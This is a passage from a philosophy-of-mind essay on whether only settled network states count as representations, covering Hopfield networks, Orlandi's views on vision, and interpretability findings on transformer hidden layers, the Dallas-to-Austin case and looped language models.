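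O'Brien and Opie called this worry idle without another explanation of how networks communicate. A better reply is to let the consumer, the part of the system that takes the state as input, set the timescale. A state is stable enough if it lasts until its consumer can respond. How fast the consumer works is a fact about the system, so the researcher doesn't choose the timescale. O'Brien and Opie can't easily accept this, because they want experience to depend only on what happens inside a single network. Someone interested only in representation can accept it, but must also accept that a transient state may count as stable for a fast consumer and not for a slow one.

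### Responding before the network has settled

The psychologists Axel Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez raised a more serious difficulty. In many network models, one stage starts to process its input before the stage that supplies that input has settled. Unsettled patterns therefore affect the rest of the system, and Cleeremans and Jiménez see no reason to regard them as less representational than stable ones.

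Suppose an engineer connects a seventh unit to the bird network as a robin detector. It sums the six units' values, with a weight of +1 for each feature that a robin has and −1 for each feature that it lacks. The total is 2 at the start, 4 in the middle state and 6 at the end. If the seventh unit comes on when the total exceeds 5, it responds only to the settled state, but if it comes on when the total exceeds 3, it also responds to the middle state. The six units go through the same states in both cases, so the seventh unit's threshold determines whether a transient state affects later processing.

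Brain damage may provide a real case. Damage to the right parietal lobe can leave people with neglect, a condition in which they ignore things on their left. In a commentary on O'Brien and Opie, Marco Zorzi and Carlo Umiltà describe a patient who couldn't read words on his left or even detect that letters were there. But he responded faster to a word on his right if a related word had just appeared on his left. In network models, this happens because the network starts processing the second word from the pattern that the first word left behind, and related words have overlapping patterns.

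Zorzi and Umiltà argue that the unseen word must have produced activity that reflected its meaning. They mention a proposal that such activity is of lower quality than normal, which might mean that it never becomes stable. If so, an unsettled pattern with a meaning affected the patient's behaviour. If the pattern did settle, the case doesn't count against the argument that only settled states represent, but O'Brien and Opie must then explain a stable pattern without a conscious experience.

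A defender of the argument can reply that responses to unsettled activity are provisional. The second network may start early, but it can't finish until its input is steady, and by then the early activity has gone. This is often true, but Rumelhart and colleagues point out that the state a network reaches depends partly on where it starts. Early input can push the second network towards one settled state, and it may stay there even after the input has been corrected. The seventh unit might also trigger something irreversible, such as the shutter of a wildlife camera. So whether anything responds to transient states depends on the system, and a researcher has to find out whether it happens in the one she is studying.

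### Contents that come in degrees

Smolensky's view that units stand for something finer than everyday concepts is a good reason to distrust a neat label on a transient state, but not to think that the state has no content, since the label may simply fit its content badly.

The network of room features that Smolensky discusses shows what a state might represent before the network settles. When Rumelhart and colleagues fixed "oven" and "ceiling" as present, the network first added a coffee cup, weakly, and then a sink and a refrigerator. Next it made the room small and added a toaster and a coffee pot, and it ended with a complete typical kitchen. Because the units can take any value between 0 and 1, one could read an early state as "there is an oven, and there may well be a coffee cup". This would be misleading if the room had no coffee cup, so an early state can be wrong in much the same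 way as the final one.

The defender may object that a reading of a whole transient state depends on the labels the designers gave these units. It does, but so does the reading of the final state as a kitchen. She might also object that the middle state in the bird network depended on the random order of the updates, and that it seems odd for chance to determine what that state represented about the bird. But two people who solve the same crossword in different orders will have different words on the page halfway through, and the words in both grids still have meanings.

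O'Brien and Opie instead suggest that activation patterns get their content from a correspondence of structure, in which differences between patterns mirror differences between the things they stand for. Their example is NETtalk, a program that turns English spelling into speech sounds, although it works in a single pass rather than settling by feedback. They think that no pattern exists to take part in such a correspondence until a network is stable, which again depends on their claim about firing rates. In a simulated network, one can measure how far the half-finished kitchen is from a finished kitchen or office, as with any other pattern.

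The premise about concept words also supports the argument less than it seems to, because it applies to settled states too. On Smolensky's account, the pattern for coffee varies with its context, so the word "coffee" fits even a settled pattern only approximately. If states with only approximate labels did not represent, few settled states would represent either.

### Settled states that nobody stored

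The bird network has a second settled state, which is the exact reverse of the robin and also has an energy of −15. The network settles there if four of the six features in the initial input are wrong for a robin. The state has no red breast, brown back or thin beak, but it does have webbed feet, a long neck and swimming. A researcher who found it might label it "swan", although nobody trained the network on swans.

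Hopfield found that reversed patterns were stable in his own networks too. He also found other unexpected stable states when he stored five random patterns in networks of 30 units and started the networks from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in memories he had assigned, about 5% ended very close to one, and the remaining 10% ended in "stable states of no obvious meaning".

Hopfield and colleagues later explained one class of these spurious states as blends. A network might store "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey". White and black are opposite patterns in their example, so they cancel out, leaving Harold's grey. Two of the three memories contain the name Walter, so the network can settle on "Walter, grey", which nobody stored. In their 16-unit illustration, this blend agrees with each of the three memories at 12 units. By the energy formula used for the robin, each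 memory has an energy of −104 and the blend has −72. Although the blend's energy is higher, changing any one of its units would raise it further, so the network stays there.

Some blended states make more sense than others. When Rumelhart and colleagues held the "bed" and "sofa" units on in the room network, it settled on something like a large, fancy bedroom with an easy chair and a fireplace. The Necker cube network, given strong input, occasionally settled on an impossible cube with two front faces. All these states are stable and distinct, and could drive what a larger system does next. A network can therefore settle into a state that doesn't represent something it has learned, or even something that could exist.

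A defender can accept this, because the argument concludes only that settled states may represent. She can even welcome some of the blends, since a representation must be capable of being wrong and "Walter, grey" resembles a false memory. But this blend can be false only because its two halves already stood for a name and a colour. Settling did not give them those meanings, nor did it give any meaning to Hopfield's 10%.

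Requiring more than stability may help. Hopfield and colleagues tried a procedure they called unlearning, in which they started the network at random, let it settle, and then adjusted the weights slightly to weaken whatever state it had reached. In a network of 32 units with five memories, this made the memories more equally easy to reach and greatly reduced the share of runs that ended in spurious states. The procedure treats memories and blends alike, but it works because blends are typically less stable. A defender could therefore require that a settled state survive some unlearning. This would remove many accidental states, but too much unlearning destroys the memories as well, and a state that survives may still have no meaning.

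### Mangan's objection

The cognitive scientist Bruce Mangan accepted much of O'Brien and Opie's approach but thought their insistence on full settling was a step backwards. In *What's new here?*, he called the result "fairly rigid" and closer in spirit to classical AI than to network models. Networks had seemed to offer an alternative to all-or-nothing symbols, with states that could be partly formed and change continuously, and other network theories of consciousness made use of this. O'Brien and Opie brought back a sharp boundary between settled patterns and everything else.

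Mangan also objects that networks yield the most information once they have fully settled. If every settled state were conscious, the brain's unconscious networks could never settle and would lose this advantage, and Mangan finds no evidence that they do. Cleeremans and Jiménez add that the light receptors in the eye can have stable patterns of activity that we are never aware of. These are strong objections to identifying stable patterns with experiences, but they don't affect the claim that only settled states represent.

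The charge of rigidity does affect her. O'Brien and Opie reply that real neural networks can settle many times a second, so a rapid series of stable states can seem to flow. They can also point out that their boundary differs somewhat from the old one, since classical theories put symbols on both sides of the line between conscious and unconscious thought. But the boundary is clear only in a network like the six-unit one, where a last unit flips and nothing changes afterwards. Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, showed that networks whose units take intermediate values behave in very similar ways. Such units can approach their final values gradually, with no last flip. A researcher would then have to choose a cut-off, such as within 1% of the final values, and a consumer would respond almost identically to states just inside and just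 outside it.

Another commentator, the philosopher Hugh Clapin, suggests a way to do without the cut-off. He argues that information is explicit to the extent that a system can easily put it to many different uses. Activation patterns are usually more explicit than weights, but only because of how the rest of the system is built. If another system could use its weights more easily than its activations, its weights would be more explicit. Settled states will usually be more explicit than transient ones because they last long enough for several consumers to respond to them, but the difference is one of degree. In the bird network with the low threshold, the middle state already has one use, switching on the robin detector, but a consumer that used it to determine whether the bird swims would still get the wrong answer.

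## The same argument applied to human vision

Most vision scientists think that the brain forms a series of representations between the retina and what a person sees. The philosopher Nico Orlandi thinks that only the last state in the series, the percept, such as the sight of a red apple on a table, is a representation. On this view, as in the argument about settled states, a recognition has content and the steps before it don't. But Orlandi bases the distinction on what the states can do, not on how long they last.

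### Marr's stages

The best-known account of the series comes from David Marr, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose book on vision appeared in 1982. Egan explains in the encyclopedia article *Vision* that Marr starts from the image on the retina, which he treats as a grid of light intensities. The visual system uses this grid to compute the "primal sketch", which shows how intensity changes across the image.

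One way to find the changes is to take differences twice. A row of eight points might have the intensities 20, 20, 20, 40, 80, 100, 100 and 100. The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 20, 40, 20, 0 and 0, and the differences between those are 0, 20, 20, −20, −20 and 0. The second list of differences changes from positive to negative where the brightness rises fastest, between 40 and 80. Marr called such a point a zero-crossing. Orlandi (2011), in *Embedded seeing-as*, quotes the principle that Marr and his colleague Hildreth applied to these points. If zero-crossings have the same position and orientation at several degrees of coarseness in the analysis of the image, they probably have a single physical cause. That cause may be the boundary of an object or a change in lighting, and the primal sketch doesn't distinguish between them.

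The next stage is the "2.5-dimensional sketch", which gives the depth and slant of the visible surfaces. Separate modules contribute to it, each using a different clue, such as motion, shading, or the difference between the two eyes' images. The motion module relies on Shimon Ullman's 1979 theorem that three views of four points that don't lie in one plane are enough to determine the three-dimensional structure of a rigid body. The module treats everything as rigid, so it will probably get the shape of wobbling jelly wrong. The modules for shading and for the two eyes don't assume rigidity, and their outputs can correct the mistake. In the last stages, the system builds a three-dimensional representation of the scene and recognises the objects in it using stored knowledge.

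### Orlandi's two conditions

Orlandi (2010), in *Are sensory properties represented in perceptual experience?*, sets two minimal conditions for a representation. The state must be able to misrepresent, so it must be able to occur without the thing it carries information about. It must also be usable in other tasks, such as forming beliefs, learning, or guiding movement. A visual experience of a red apple meets both conditions. A person can have it when no apple is there, and she can use it to reach for the apple or decide what to have for lunch.

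A response to a sudden change in light intensity isn't available in this way. Its only function is to start the next step of visual processing, and people don't form beliefs about intensity changes on their own retinas. Orlandi concludes that such states carry information without representing anything.

It is less clear that early states can't misrepresent. If a crack in a wall looks like the edge of an object, one can say that the early state responded correctly to a change in intensity and only the percept was wrong. The philosopher Tyler Burge takes a similar view of the very first stages in *Reply to Block* (2014). He holds that they have the function of correlating with features of the environment but have no accuracy conditions, so they can't be right or wrong. This is harder to say of Marr's motion module, because its output about the jelly is wrong about a shape in the world, and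 other modules can correct it before the person sees anything. If the brain contains such modules, some states between the retina and the percept can misrepresent, and Orlandi has to exclude them on grounds of availability alone.

Orlandi's positive account starts from fire alarms. An optical alarm has a beam of light and a sensor outside the beam. When smoke enters, it scatters some of the light onto the sensor and sets off the alarm. An engineer explains this by two facts, that smoke scatters light and that fire usually causes smoke, but the alarm contains no statement of either. She thinks vision works the same way. In our environment, edges usually cause sharp changes in light intensity, so the visual system produces a percept of an edge when such a change occurs. It doesn't first represent the change and then infer the edge from stored knowledge.

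This also explains errors without assuming a faulty inference. Steam or a running car can set off a fire alarm, and a crack can make a person see an edge, because each system depends on a regularity that has exceptions.

Orlandi counts it as an advantage that her account needs fewer representations and doesn't have to explain how the visual system came to know that objects are rigid. This is an advantage only if her account explains as much as its rival. One can also deny that vision represents its rules, as Hatfield did, and still speak of perceptual representations. Even if vision stores no assumptions about edges, its early states might represent something, and Orlandi needs the availability condition to rule this out.

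### Bumps and hollows

Bayesian models seem to pose a problem for Orlandi, because they describe seeing as testing hypotheses. In *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, she discusses a picture of shaded dots that people typically see as bumps lit from above. The same picture could show hollows lit from below, and the dots do look like hollows when the picture is upside down.

A Bayesian model explains this by the rule

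$$P(\text{scene}\mid\text{image})\;\propto\;P(\text{image}\mid\text{scene})\;P(\text{scene})$$

where $P(\text{scene})$, the prior, is how probable the scene was before the image arrived. Suppose that light comes from above in 90% of scenes and that bumps and hollows are equally common. Bumps lit from above then make up 45% of scenes and hollows lit from below make up 5%. Both would produce the image equally well, so the probability of bumps is 45 out of 50, or 90%. The upside-down image fits hollows lit from above or bumps lit from below, and the same calculation now gives 90% for hollows.

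In a predictive version of the model, the brain also uses its current hypothesis to generate a mock input, compares this with the real input, and revises the hypothesis if the error is large. On the usual reading, the hypotheses, the priors and the early sensory states are all representations. Orlandi accepts this only for the hypothesis that ends up as the percept. The percept of a bump can be wrong, and here it is, since the page is flat. It also guides what the person does.

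Orlandi first argues that the model leaves out the hardest part of the problem. It begins with two hypotheses, bumps and hollows, although infinitely many scenes could in principle have produced the image. Only the incoming light can have narrowed these to two, so she asks why it can't narrow them to one. In our world, bumps are the more likely cause of this pattern of light. Researchers who study natural scene statistics measure such regularities in large collections of photographs. They use them to explain, for example, why a grey patch looks darker on a light background than an identical patch does on a dark one. In natural scenes, light backgrounds usually surround light patches, so a patch on a light background that sends no more light to the eye than its twin on a dark one is probably a darker surface under stronger light.

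The philosopher Michael Rescorla objected that an explanation can be good even if it leaves something else unexplained. A physicist can explain a planet's acceleration by its mass and the force on it, without explaining where the force comes from. Orlandi answers that the comparison fails, because narrowing down the hypotheses is the same kind of problem that the model was supposed to solve. She has a point about the starting list of hypotheses, but her conclusion that priors are unnecessary doesn't follow. The picture sends the same light to everyone, so if a person from a world lit from below saw hollows where we see bumps, the difference would have to lie in our brains, even though our environments had caused it.

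Orlandi allows for such a difference, but she calls it a bias and denies that it is a representation. A bias in her sense can be as simple as a connection that makes one group of neurons more likely to fire when another does. She compares priors to valves. Priors make some percepts more likely than others without acting as premises, and people can use them only for seeing. Human vision works as though light came from above and slightly to the left, but nobody is aware of assuming this. Biases tend to resist contrary evidence, as visual illusions do. Bayesian models also successfully describe cells in the retinas of salamanders and rabbits, and in her view those cells represent nothing.

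She applies the same argument to the early sensory states of predictive models. If these states track the incoming light, they are too closely tied to what is present to count as representations. If they signal errors, they concern only the brain's own condition. Either way, they don't guide what the person does.

A commenter on the paper, signing as Jakob, replied that these biases are not arbitrary, because their strengths match the evidence the system has accumulated, as Bayes' rule requires. He considers this to be Bayesian inference. Hatfield and Kiefer have the same disagreement about how much a process needs before it counts as inference.

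Evidence that priors change is more informative. In 2004, Adams, Graf and Ernst found that experience can alter the light-from-above prior. In a 2007 experiment, Ernst gave people objects whose stiffness and brightness, normally unrelated, were correlated, and stiffer objects came to look brighter to them. Someone who thinks the brain encodes priors can explain why the percept changed in that direction. Orlandi says that the wiring changed, and a reviewer of her 2014 book, *The Innocent Eye*, complained that this doesn't explain why a particular history produces a particular wiring. She can partly answer by pointing to how training sets a neural network's weights. The reviewer also said that nobody had shown how a network could account for all these effects without encoding suitable priors, and calling the weights "biases" doesn't show that they don't encode priors.

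### A red disc without its partner

In *Vision and abstraction*, Mole and Zhao (2016) try to refute Orlandi on her own terms. In her 2014 book, she argued that storing information and having causal effects isn't enough to make a state a representation, because too many things have such states. She proposed that a representation must store something more abstract. It must concern something absent, which isn't currently affecting the senses or affects them only in part, and something distal, which stays constant while the light on the retina changes. Mole and Zhao accept this proposal and her view that evidence, rather than a general argument about the concept of representation, should decide whether vision uses representations.

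Their main evidence is an experiment with 56 students. Each student saw 400 arrays of coloured discs over about 15 minutes, with each array shown for one second and followed by a one-second pause. Each array had three to ten discs placed on an invisible four-by-four grid. The students pressed a button whenever two discs had the same colour, a task meant to keep their attention on the screen.

For half the students, the colours came in fixed pairs. For example, a red disc always had a blue disc immediately to its right, wherever the pair appeared on the grid, and a green disc always had a pink one immediately below it. For the other half, red discs were also always on the left of a pair, but the disc on the right could have various colours. Red discs therefore had a neighbour on their right in both groups, but red predicted blue only in the first.

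After a short rest, the students saw a single disc for a tenth of a second, waited three seconds, and clicked where it had been. Compared with the other group, students who had seen the fixed pairs placed the disc closer to where its missing partner would have been. For instance, they placed a lone red disc farther to the right.

Yu and Zhao (2018), in *Object representations are biased toward each other through statistical learning*, report what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The shift was small on the screen but occurred for all four kinds of pair, and the average difference between the groups was about 1.1 standard deviations. No student could name a correct colour pair. The effect also appeared in 80 students who saw black shapes instead of coloured discs. In another experiment, students saw coloured lines one after another and remembered a line as tilted towards the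 one that had usually followed it.

Mole and Zhao argue that the students had stored a representation by Orlandi's standard. When the lone red disc appeared, the screen had shown no blue disc for minutes, so the information concerned something absent. It was also distal, because the pairs had appeared all over the grid and cast many different images on the retina, so no single property of the light corresponded to having a blue neighbour.

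Orlandi's 2010 condition of availability is harder to assess. Yu and Zhao also showed students two pairs of discs and asked which looked more familiar. The students chose the real pair 58.7% of the time, reliably above the 50% expected from guessing, so information about the pairs affected a second task. But students who did better on this test didn't show a larger shift in their clicks, so the two effects may depend on different stored states.

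### Did the students see the disc in the wrong place?

The experiment counts against Orlandi only if the stored information affected what the students saw. She accepts that vision produces representations and that memory and attention can then use them. If the students saw the disc correctly and misremembered it during the three-second wait, the result is compatible with her view. Yu and Zhao themselves describe the effect as a change in how visual memory represents objects, which makes this a serious possibility.

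Mole and Zhao suggest that the students may have experienced the blue disc as missing, the way people notice the silence when a background hum stops, and that this affected where they clicked. They admit that the result doesn't require this explanation. On attention, they reply that it works through competition among representations within visual processing, so an effect of attention can also be an effect on vision. Attention can also just direct the eyes or mind to a place, but that happens within fractions of a second, and they think it can't explain an effect of pairs last seen minutes earlier. They grant that memory plays a part and deny only that the whole effect occurs outside vision.

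The argument for human vision relies on a 2013 experiment by Peter Kok and colleagues. Twenty-four people judged which way a cloud of moving dots was drifting. Three-quarters of a second before the dots appeared, a tone indicated their likely direction, though only two participants guessed this. Participants' judgements shifted towards the direction the tone predicted. Using brain scans, Kok and colleagues could reconstruct the judged direction from activity in the visual cortex, and the early visual areas gave better reconstructions than the later ones. Learned information thus seems to reach early vision. But these scans are too slow to rule out that the early areas received the information only after the person had decided.

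Aitken, Turner and Kok (2020), in *Prior Expectations of Motion Direction Modulate Early Sensory Processing*, tested this with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic signals millisecond by millisecond. People judged the direction of moving dots after hearing a tone that predicted it. One tone meant a 60% chance that the dots would move at 27 degrees, and another meant the same for 63 degrees. The researchers trained a decoder on separate recordings of people watching moving dots that were irrelevant to their task, then applied it to the main task. By 150 milliseconds after the dots appeared, the decoded direction had shifted towards the predicted one. People whose judgements shifted more also showed a larger shift in the brain signal, although this analysis was exploratory. The timing makes it less likely that the effect is only feedback from a finished decision, though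 the researchers note that the effect may come after the first wave of visual processing.

These results make Mole and Zhao's reading of the disc experiment more plausible, but they come from a different task. A tone that predicts motion might affect early vision even if colour pairs affect only memory. Mole and Zhao call their conclusion provisional, since new results could again support Orlandi.

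Orlandi could also describe what the students learned as a bias. Repeated exposure might have strengthened connections so that a red disc shifts activity to the right, without any state that stands for the absent blue one. Her two descriptions then conflict, because information about something absent and distal should count as a representation by the standard of her 2014 book, but a tendency in the connections shouldn't by her account of priors. We can't tell from the clicks alone whether a red disc activates a temporary state for "blue" or the connections just shift the response to the right.

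### Where to draw the line

Another reviewer of *The Innocent Eye* objected that Orlandi's test of abstraction counts too many states as representations. The light receptors in the eye add up and average light over time, and they ignore wide variations in its wavelength and intensity. If ignoring variation is enough for abstraction, representation begins at the retina. Orlandi can exclude the receptors by also requiring that a state guide what the whole person does. A defender of Marr can reply that this requirement is reasonable for beliefs and percepts but too strict for the simpler representations that early vision might use.

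The choice of consumer has the same effect. When a reader suggested that the next stage of visual processing might count as the consumer of an early state, Orlandi agreed that the larger system uses such states. But she doubted that this is enough to make them representations, and warned that a more liberal test would also count states of the immune and digestive systems as representations. A response to an intensity change fails her test because the person can't use it for other tasks, but it would pass at least that part of the test if the next stage of processing could be the consumer.

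All of this holds whether or not the brain works with symbols, although Orlandi thinks neural networks suit her view. She traces them to the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who thought the brain settles into a state of minimum energy, and she says we can regard their lower and intermediate units as mere causal intermediaries. Egan groups network models with theories that describe vision in psychological terms, because they typically appeal to representations, memory and learning. Orlandi and Egan can agree about a network's units and weights and still disagree about whether its intermediate states represent anything. To find out whether the colour pairs changed what the students saw, someone would have to record the students' early visual activity while a red disc appears alone, as Aitken and colleagues did with the moving dots.

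## Hidden layers of deep networks as intermediate stages

Most networks in use today, such as image classifiers and language models, never settle. They compute each output in a fixed number of steps and then stop, whether or not another step would change anything. The argument that only settled states represent was about transient states, so it can't simply carry over to hidden layers, which are intermediate in a different sense.

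### A stage in a single pass

The pattern for a robin that swims was an unfinished version of the settled pattern, and the same weights governed every update. In a deep network, by contrast, a hidden layer passes its values to other units through weights that training has fitted to that layer. The wheel unit's activity is not an unfinished version of the answer "sports car", just as "$I$ down" in the circuit derivation was not an unfinished version of "$V_2$ up".

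In a simple feed-forward network, the values in a hidden layer are the next layer's only input. If two photographs produced exactly the same values in one layer, every later layer would also produce the same values for both. The values in each layer must therefore contain all the information about a photograph that affects the network's answer.

In a deep network, the next layer responds to a hidden layer's state as a whole, so the argument's main premise, that nothing in the system responds to an intermediate state in this way, does not hold. The stability requirement is easy to meet, since the values only have to last until the next layer has used them. The premise about settled states does not apply, because the output is the last layer's activity and not a state in which the network comes to rest.

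The requirement that something in the system respond to a state's content still applies, and so does the warning that concept words may be the researcher's own approximations. A layer's consumer can be unaffected by the property a researcher has labelled, just as the output of the two-unit network did not depend on $h_2$ when its weight was 0.

### Layers that add to a running vector

Language models complicate this picture, because their layers share something with a settling network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. It processes these vectors in a series of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a second part, called an MLP, which works on each token separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a block turns the vectors $x$ into $x'$ as follows:

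$$\hat{x}=x+\text{Attention}(x),\qquad x'=\hat{x}+\text{MLP}(\hat{x})$$

Each part of a block adds its result to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A contribution stays in the total unless a later block cancels it, so an early layer can influence a much later one directly. After the last block, an output step compares the vector with every token in the vocabulary and gives each token a score, which the model converts into the probability that the token comes next.

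Because the vector has the same length at every layer, a researcher can apply the output step early and see which word the unfinished vector makes most likely. This technique is called the "logit lens". *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2020 blog post by a writer known as Nostalgebraist.

Suppose the vector had only two numbers, a score for "Austin" followed by a score for "Texas". After an early block it is (0.5, 2), which gives "Texas" a probability of 82%. A later block adds (2.5, −1), making it (3, 1), which gives "Austin" a probability of 88%. This could mean that the model's initial answer was "Texas" and the later block corrected it, or that "Texas" was never an answer but an intermediate step in working out "Austin". Early decoding can't distinguish these, because the model never applies the output step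 at that point. The later blocks use the early vector, and they may use it for something quite different from naming a word.

### Approaching an answer or passing through stages

If the layers gradually improve a guess, a transformer is something like a settling network that stops after a fixed number of updates. Early decoding gives this view some support. Blayney and colleagues decoded the vectors of four language models layer by layer on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions, and accuracy tended to rise towards the final layers. Other researchers had already found that the later layers of ordinary transformers mainly refine the probabilities for the next word.

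Blayney and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to pick out the correct answer to the same questions. The probes did best in the middle layers, which fits the gradual view less well than the first measurement does. If the layers only improved a guess, the two measures should rise together. It seems instead that the middle layers hold the relevant information in a form that a trained probe can decode but the output step can't yet use, and that later layers convert it into a choice of word.

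Attention also changes with depth. Blayney and colleagues use a mixing score, which is 0 if a token attends to a single token and 1 if it spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens. With four tokens available, attending equally to two of them gives $\log 2/\log 4=0.5$. In ordinary transformers this score can change abruptly from one layer to the next, and it often peaks early, when the model is gathering information from other words. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the paths they traced usually began with features for particular words, went through more abstract features, and ended with features that promote particular outputs.

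The evidence favours distinct stages for most of the pass and gradual refinement near the end. An early decoding is therefore a reasonable guide to a late layer but a poor one to an early layer. However, "mixing" and "refinement" only describe what a layer does in general. To identify the content of a particular state, a researcher needs a task for which she can say what the middle step should be.

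### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A person would probably think first of Texas and then of its capital. The model might do something similar, or it might have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

To find out, they built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million features, and traced which features influenced which others on this prompt. They grouped the important ones by hand. The "Dallas" group and, to a lesser extent, a "state" group activated a "Texas" group. The "capital" group activated features that promote the names of capitals in general. Together, these and the "Texas" features raised the probability of "Austin".

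This was only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it on that model, using labels and groups they had fixed in advance. Normally, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened too, and the most likely answers became the capitals of other states, Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When they suppressed the "capital" features instead, the "Texas" features stayed largely unchanged, and the most likely answer became the middle step itself, "Texas", at 66%.

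Replacing "Texas" with "California" was one of five swaps. For each, the researchers ran a similar prompt about another place and found the features that played the same role as the "Texas" features. They then activated those features in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the "Texas" features.

| Features activated instead of "Texas" | City in the prompt they came from | Strength, relative to original | Most likely answer |
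|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2 times | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2 times | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8 times | Victoria, 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8 times | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8 times | Constantinople, 93% |

The word "Dallas" remained in the prompt every time, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced these answers. The later layers evidently take the intermediate representation as input and return the capital of whichever region it stands for.

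This is the strongest counterexample to the view that the stages before a network's final state represent nothing. The middle state changes the output in a way that fits its supposed content, as Cao's condition requires. It can also be false. After the swap, the model has a middle state for California in a sentence about Dallas, so it answers "Sacramento", the capital of California rather than Texas. Ramsey's firing pin does one thing in one way, whereas here the same later layers handle six regions. "They find the capital of the region" covers all six cases, and six separate causal descriptions would miss what the cases have in common.

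Someone who still limits representation to recognitions could reasonably reply that the model recognises Texas partway through the pass. But this reply gives up the original claim, because recognitions would then occur in hidden layers too, and coming before the output would no longer rule a state out as a representation.

Lindsey and colleagues point out most of the result's limits themselves. They found a direct connection from the "Dallas" features to "Austin", so the two-step route operates alongside a direct one. The "Texas" group contains features with narrower meanings, such as one that responds to text about law and government in Texas. The word "Texas" is the researchers' summary of what these features jointly contribute on this prompt, much as Smolensky would expect of a conceptual-level description. The regions that are not US states needed a much stronger push, which suggests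 to Lindsey and colleagues that they fit less naturally into the mechanism. A push that large may also put the model into states that it never reaches in normal use.

The substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly, and it takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't be used to explain why the original attends to one word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples, which they call "existence proofs", from the successes. The Dallas case shows that a hidden-layer state can work as a middle step, but not how often this happens. Earlier studies they cite found two-step recall on some prompts and not on others.

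Some of those studies also explain a kind of failure that has no counterpart in the bird network. A model may work out the first step only after the pass has gone through the layers that could have carried out the second, so those layers never receive the middle state. One proposed remedy is to give earlier layers access to what later layers have computed.

### Language models that repeat their layers

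Looped language models, also called recurrent-depth models, offer that kind of access. They run the vectors through the same stack of layers several times before producing a word, so what the last layer computes in one loop can reach the first layer in the next. Since the weights are the same each time, it makes sense to ask whether such a model settles. Its state $z$ is at a fixed point for an input $x$ if another loop $F$ would leave it unchanged:

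$$z^*=F(z^*;x)$$

Blayney and colleagues tested four looped models on 256 mathematics problems and compared each state with the state after 128 loops. Three of the models (Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to looping) quickly approached fixed points. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting.

Even after a looped model settles, its state still changes from layer to layer, because each layer in the loop has its own fixed point. For example, a loop might have two layers that act on a single number, where the first halves the number and adds 3, and the second halves the result. Starting from 10, the first layer gives 8 and the second gives 4. The next loop gives 5 and 2.5, and the one after that gives 4.25 and 2.125. The outputs of the two layers approach 4 and 2, and the loop then repeats those values. If the 3 comes from the input, a different input leads to a different cycle. With 6 instead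 of 3, the two values approach 8 and 4. The three models that settled all feed the input back in on every loop. In tests on untrained networks, Blayney and colleagues found that none of the designs they tried was stable without this.

The states in such a cycle don't fit the old division between intermediate steps and stable states, because they are both. The value 4 is a step on the way to 2, but it is also stable, since it comes back unchanged on every loop and the second layer responds to it each time. Blayney and colleagues also found that in most of their models each loop goes through stages like those of an ordinary transformer. A network can therefore settle into a sequence of distinct stages. The later loops of Ouro are hard to describe as a steady approach to an answer, because early decoding becomes less accurate before it improves again. This happens because the first layers turn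 the vector from a choice of word into something else.

The tokens in a text settle after different numbers of loops. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, counted a token in Huginn as settled once each further loop changed its vector by less than 2%. Some tokens settled before others that came earlier in the text, and a token's position correlated only weakly with the number of loops it needed (0.14).

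Huang and colleagues also describe a test that bears on whether anything responds to transient states. When a looped model processes a new word, attention in each loop normally reads the states computed for earlier words in the same loop, so it reads intermediate states as well as final ones. The test replaces all these states with those from the last loop. This barely changes Huginn's accuracy on mathematics problems, but Ouro's accuracy collapses. In a model with 1.6 billion weights that they trained with a fixed number of loops, accuracy on such problems fell from 50.6% to 21.2%. Models that they trained with varying numbers of loops stayed within 0.4 points of their original average over a range of tests.

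Huginn apparently doesn't need the transient states of earlier words to process later ones, as the argument about settled states assumed, but Ouro does. The collapse doesn't show that Ouro's transient states have contents that its final states lack, because the early loops may be unable to use final states in their format. Either way, Ouro depends on states that haven't settled, and whether a model does so depends on how engineers trained it.

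Developers disagree about whether looped models should settle. Some use a few loops without aiming for a fixed point, while others train for one and loop much longer. *Solve the Loop* (2026) builds settling into the design. One network produces an initial output vector, a second refines it until further refinement hardly changes it, and the model then decodes the result. This is close to Hopfield's idea, since only the approximate resting state goes on to the output step. Blayney and colleagues found that stable models keep working in the same way when run for more loops than in training, whereas unstable ones drift, but their study leaves open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

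### Reasoning in written words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which brings back something like serial symbol processing. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can get only so far in one pass, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back for the next step. In an ordinary transformer, attention can carry hidden states forward to later tokens but not back to an earlier layer, so a result that emerges in the last layer can reach the first layer only as a written token.

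If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas", the word "Texas" is either there or not, whereas researchers can activate the hidden "Texas" features at twice or eight times their usual strength. Even if "Texas" and "Oklahoma" were both likely, the model has to write one of them. The next step starts from the text that the last step extended, as in the symbolic derivation for the circuit. Rumelhart and colleagues described multiplication on paper in much the same way, with each written digit helping the person to see the next.

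The resemblance is limited, because the whole network computes what comes next numerically from the text so far, rather than applying a stored rule that matches the shape of the word "Texas" and adds the next line. The process is serial and symbolic between words but sub-symbolic within each pass.

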